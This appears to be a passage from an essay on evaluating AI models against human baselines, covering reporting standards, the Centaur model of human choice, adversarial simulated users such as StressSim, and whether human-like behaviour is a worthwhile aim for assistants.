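Without data from people, even a consistent pattern among models is hard to interpret. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026), a small test of how models find evidence in stories, acknowledges that without human data it can't tell whether a result comes from its test items or from habits specific to models.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers with a human baseline should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the researchers recruited them and how they scored. They should also report the resources participants could use and any differences between the human test and the model's. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another point of reference. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared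 three leading developers' reports with this standard and found that they included many of the details inconsistently and left out a few altogether.

In a test of adaptation, a person who has met one rule change will expect another, so the first change measures something different from the fifth. The report should also say how many changes each participant had already met, whether the instructions warned of them, and whether the model received the same warning. Burnell and colleagues recommend giving people and models the same instructions, examples, response format and tools. *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, comes close to doing this. Seven people judged each of its 1,200 scenarios under the same instructions as the models, except that they picked an answer with a switch instead of writing it in a computer-readable format.

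Pay, time and permitted aids affect what a human baseline measures. *AwarenessBench* (2026) paid participants $70 for a test of up to five hours and allowed calculators but no AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants earned £15 an hour, spent about three minutes on each question and could use AI tools but not rely on them exclusively. Allowing AI tools suits a study of how people and AI work together, but a model that beat these participants would have beaten people who could use AI help.

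The right participants for a human baseline depend on the task. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This suits card sorting and unfamiliar games, but most adults would fail even the original versions of AGNI's terminal tasks, so a baseline for those tasks should come from people who can do the original versions.

The average human score also isn't enough. If people average 80%, everyone may have solved about 80% of the tasks, or four people in five may have solved them all while the fifth solved none. A model that solves 80% would be typical in the first case but would beat only one person in five in the second. Burnell and colleagues therefore place each model within the distribution of human scores.

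Few benchmarks report this much. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, or whether a test measures what it claims to measure. Of the papers, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, 32.4% compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers conferences only through 2024, so it excludes most of the agent tests discussed so far.

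Benchmark labels can also be a poor guide to what people think. Ying and colleagues asked 117 people to answer questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, ethics and social situations. On average, their responses matched the official answer 69.7% of the time. One question concerned the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official label was "unsupportive", but people rated it 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. A model with a perfect score on such questions would be unlike most people. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective benchmarks, so the disagreement is probably smaller on tasks with a clear right answer.

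### Centaur, a model trained to predict people

Unlike most of the models discussed so far, which were built to do tasks well, Centaur was built to predict what people do. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on text descriptions of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. The model learned to predict each choice from the instructions and what had happened so far in the experiment.

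Centaur then predicted people it hadn't seen in training better than existing psychological models in all but one of the experiments compared. Its average score corresponds to assigning a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the psychological models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also predicted people well when Binz and colleagues replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, added a third option to a two-option game, or used logic problems, which the training had excluded.

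These predictions use the person's own earlier choices, which may reveal a lot about the next one, so Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play three games by itself. In one, it averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8, and a statistical test supported a real difference of less than three points. In another, some people repeated choices that had been rewarded and others planned ahead using what they knew about the game. Centaur's runs showed a similar mixture. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critical analysis, accepts that the model reproduces how people fall short of the best strategy here.

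This is good evidence of similar choices, and in some games of a similar spread of strategies. It is more doubtful that Centaur explains those choices. *Centaur: A model without a theory* calls the data valuable but disputes the model's contribution to theory, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanism of cognition. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers compares Centaur and the human mind to an analogue clock and a digital clock, which show the same time but work differently.

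Bowers and his colleagues also tested Centaur themselves. The article reports that it could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and that it could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. The digit result is a serious problem because Binz and colleagues claim that Centaur can simulate behaviour in any experiment expressible in language. The response time seems less damaging because Binz and colleagues predicted response times from how uncertain Centaur's choices were, not by asking it for them. By that method, Centaur did better than the psychological models.

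Binz defends the model partly on practical grounds, saying researchers could use it to try out experiments before running them with people, or to develop new theories. A model without a mechanism could still be useful for that if researchers check the results with real participants. The digit test shows why they need to, since a pilot study of memory with Centaur would have been badly misleading.

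Centaur also provides little evidence about whether an ordinary assistant adapts as people do. Llama predicted people's behavior less well before the extra training, and Binz and colleagues note that many language models lack a kind of exploration that people and Centaur share. Developers seem able to train for likeness to people, but they can't assume it comes with general ability.

### Simulated users as stand-ins

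Tests of changing goals rely on another kind of imitation, the user simulator. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio argue in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) that these simulators are often too cooperative, which makes agents look more robust than they are. Their program, StressSim, searches for ways to make a simulated user difficult without changing what the user wants. The user might reveal details late, for example, but must eventually provide everything the agent needs. Language models check that each conversation is natural and consistent.

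On the retail tasks in τ-bench, Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 55.2% of conversations with the standard user and 27.2% with StressSim. Its pass^4, the chance of succeeding four times out of four, fell from 32% to zero. Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass^4 fell from 32% to 10%.

The results show that an agent's score depends heavily on how the simulated user behaves, but the drops under StressSim don't show how much the standard simulator overstates success with real users. StressSim looks for the hardest valid conversation it can find for each task, and real travellers aren't trying to make an assistant fail. Other difficult users had less consistent effects. For example, Gemini's pass^4 on the same tasks rose to 39% when the simulated customer was emotional.

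To validate a simulator, researchers would have to test the same agents with real and simulated users who have the same goals. They could then check whether the agents' success rates and ranking stay the same, and use error consistency to check whether each agent fails on the same tasks with both kinds of user.

The same applies when people take the agent's place to provide a human baseline. Giving them the same simulated user as the model keeps the test conditions equal, but a customer who talks like a chatbot may confuse a person more than it confuses a model.

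### Practice on the test's own kind of change

Training can make a model look adaptable by making the test familiar. Burnell and colleagues recommend private test tasks because success is weak evidence of general ability if the system has already seen the solutions or strategies. But developers can still train on the same kind of task, as they can with ARC-AGI-3's private games. A model trained on thousands of read-only directories will probably handle a new one well but still fail when a file has an unexpected encoding.

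In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes an older experiment that illustrates the difference. Researchers trained GPT-3 on almost all multiplication problems up to four digits by two. It was nearly perfect on its training problems but did poorly on unseen ones, so someone who tested it only on familiar problems would have wrongly concluded that it could multiply.

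People have had practice too. A traveller who knows to look for another way to pay has probably had a card refused before. The comparison is unfair only if one side has practised and the report doesn't mention it. Researchers could test people and models before and after the same amount of practice, then measure how far any improvement carries over to other tasks.

Binz and colleagues' tests of Centaur suggest how to grade that distance, since they moved from new participants to a new story, then a new structure and then a new subject. A test of adaptation could likewise start with a new directory under the same restriction, then move to a new kind of restriction, and then to a change that affects the software's output instead of its permissions. In AGNI, training already helped less on tasks from another source.

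### Whether likeness to people is the right aim

Even if researchers could measure all five kinds of likeness, it wouldn't follow that developers should aim for them. The argument against aiming for them has three premises: people often cling to old rules, a model that adapts like a person will also cling to them, and someone who delegates a task wants it done well. If all three are true, developers should aim for models that adapt well rather than like people.

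People do cling to old rules, but it's easy to exaggerate how much. In Hao and colleagues' card-sorting test, people made only about two perseverative errors beyond those the rule changes made unavoidable. Persistence is also sometimes right, as when someone retries a payment card on a site that occasionally refuses valid ones.

Whether a human-like model would share these faults depends on how it resembles people. A model could match people's success rate without repeating their mistakes. Developers could also copy only some human habits. Ying and colleagues, who favour tests of human likeness, want to keep harmful prejudices out of models but think other biases can help with decisions.

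The third premise is strongest for tasks with a correct result, where Ying and colleagues accept that copying human errors may be counterproductive. It's less clear for questions that depend on what people think. An assistant needs to know how people use "next Friday" to interpret the phrase or decide whether to ask what the user means, but it doesn't need to misread the phrase as often as people do.

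The main reply is that people have to work with these systems. Ying and colleagues argue that users can predict an AI partner with less mental effort if it reasons and behaves as people do. Their argument also has three premises: users need to predict what an agent will do, they do so by treating it like a person, and a human-like agent is therefore more predictable.

Users clearly need to be able to predict what an assistant will do. If a traveller knows that the assistant always asks before paying, they can let it use a stored card unsupervised. Otherwise they have to watch it. The second premise is plausible when someone first uses an assistant, but people also learn how particular machines behave, and they don't expect a cash machine to act like a bank clerk.

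The last step is the weakest because people aren't especially predictable, as the modest agreement between them in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment suggests. An assistant that asks before every payment over €100 is unlike most people but very easy to predict. Partial likeness could even mislead users. If an assistant chats like a person, the traveller may assume it will remember the €900 limit as a person would.

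Researchers could test this by showing users several past runs of two equally successful agents, one that behaves like people and one that follows a few clear rules. The users would then predict what each agent would do when a site declines the card. If they predicted the rule-following agent's actions at least as well, predictability would be no reason to prefer the human-like one.

When a model simulates a user or an experimental participant, however, the whole purpose is for it to behave like a person. Real travellers sometimes forget to mention their budget, so a simulated traveller who always mentions it is a poor substitute.
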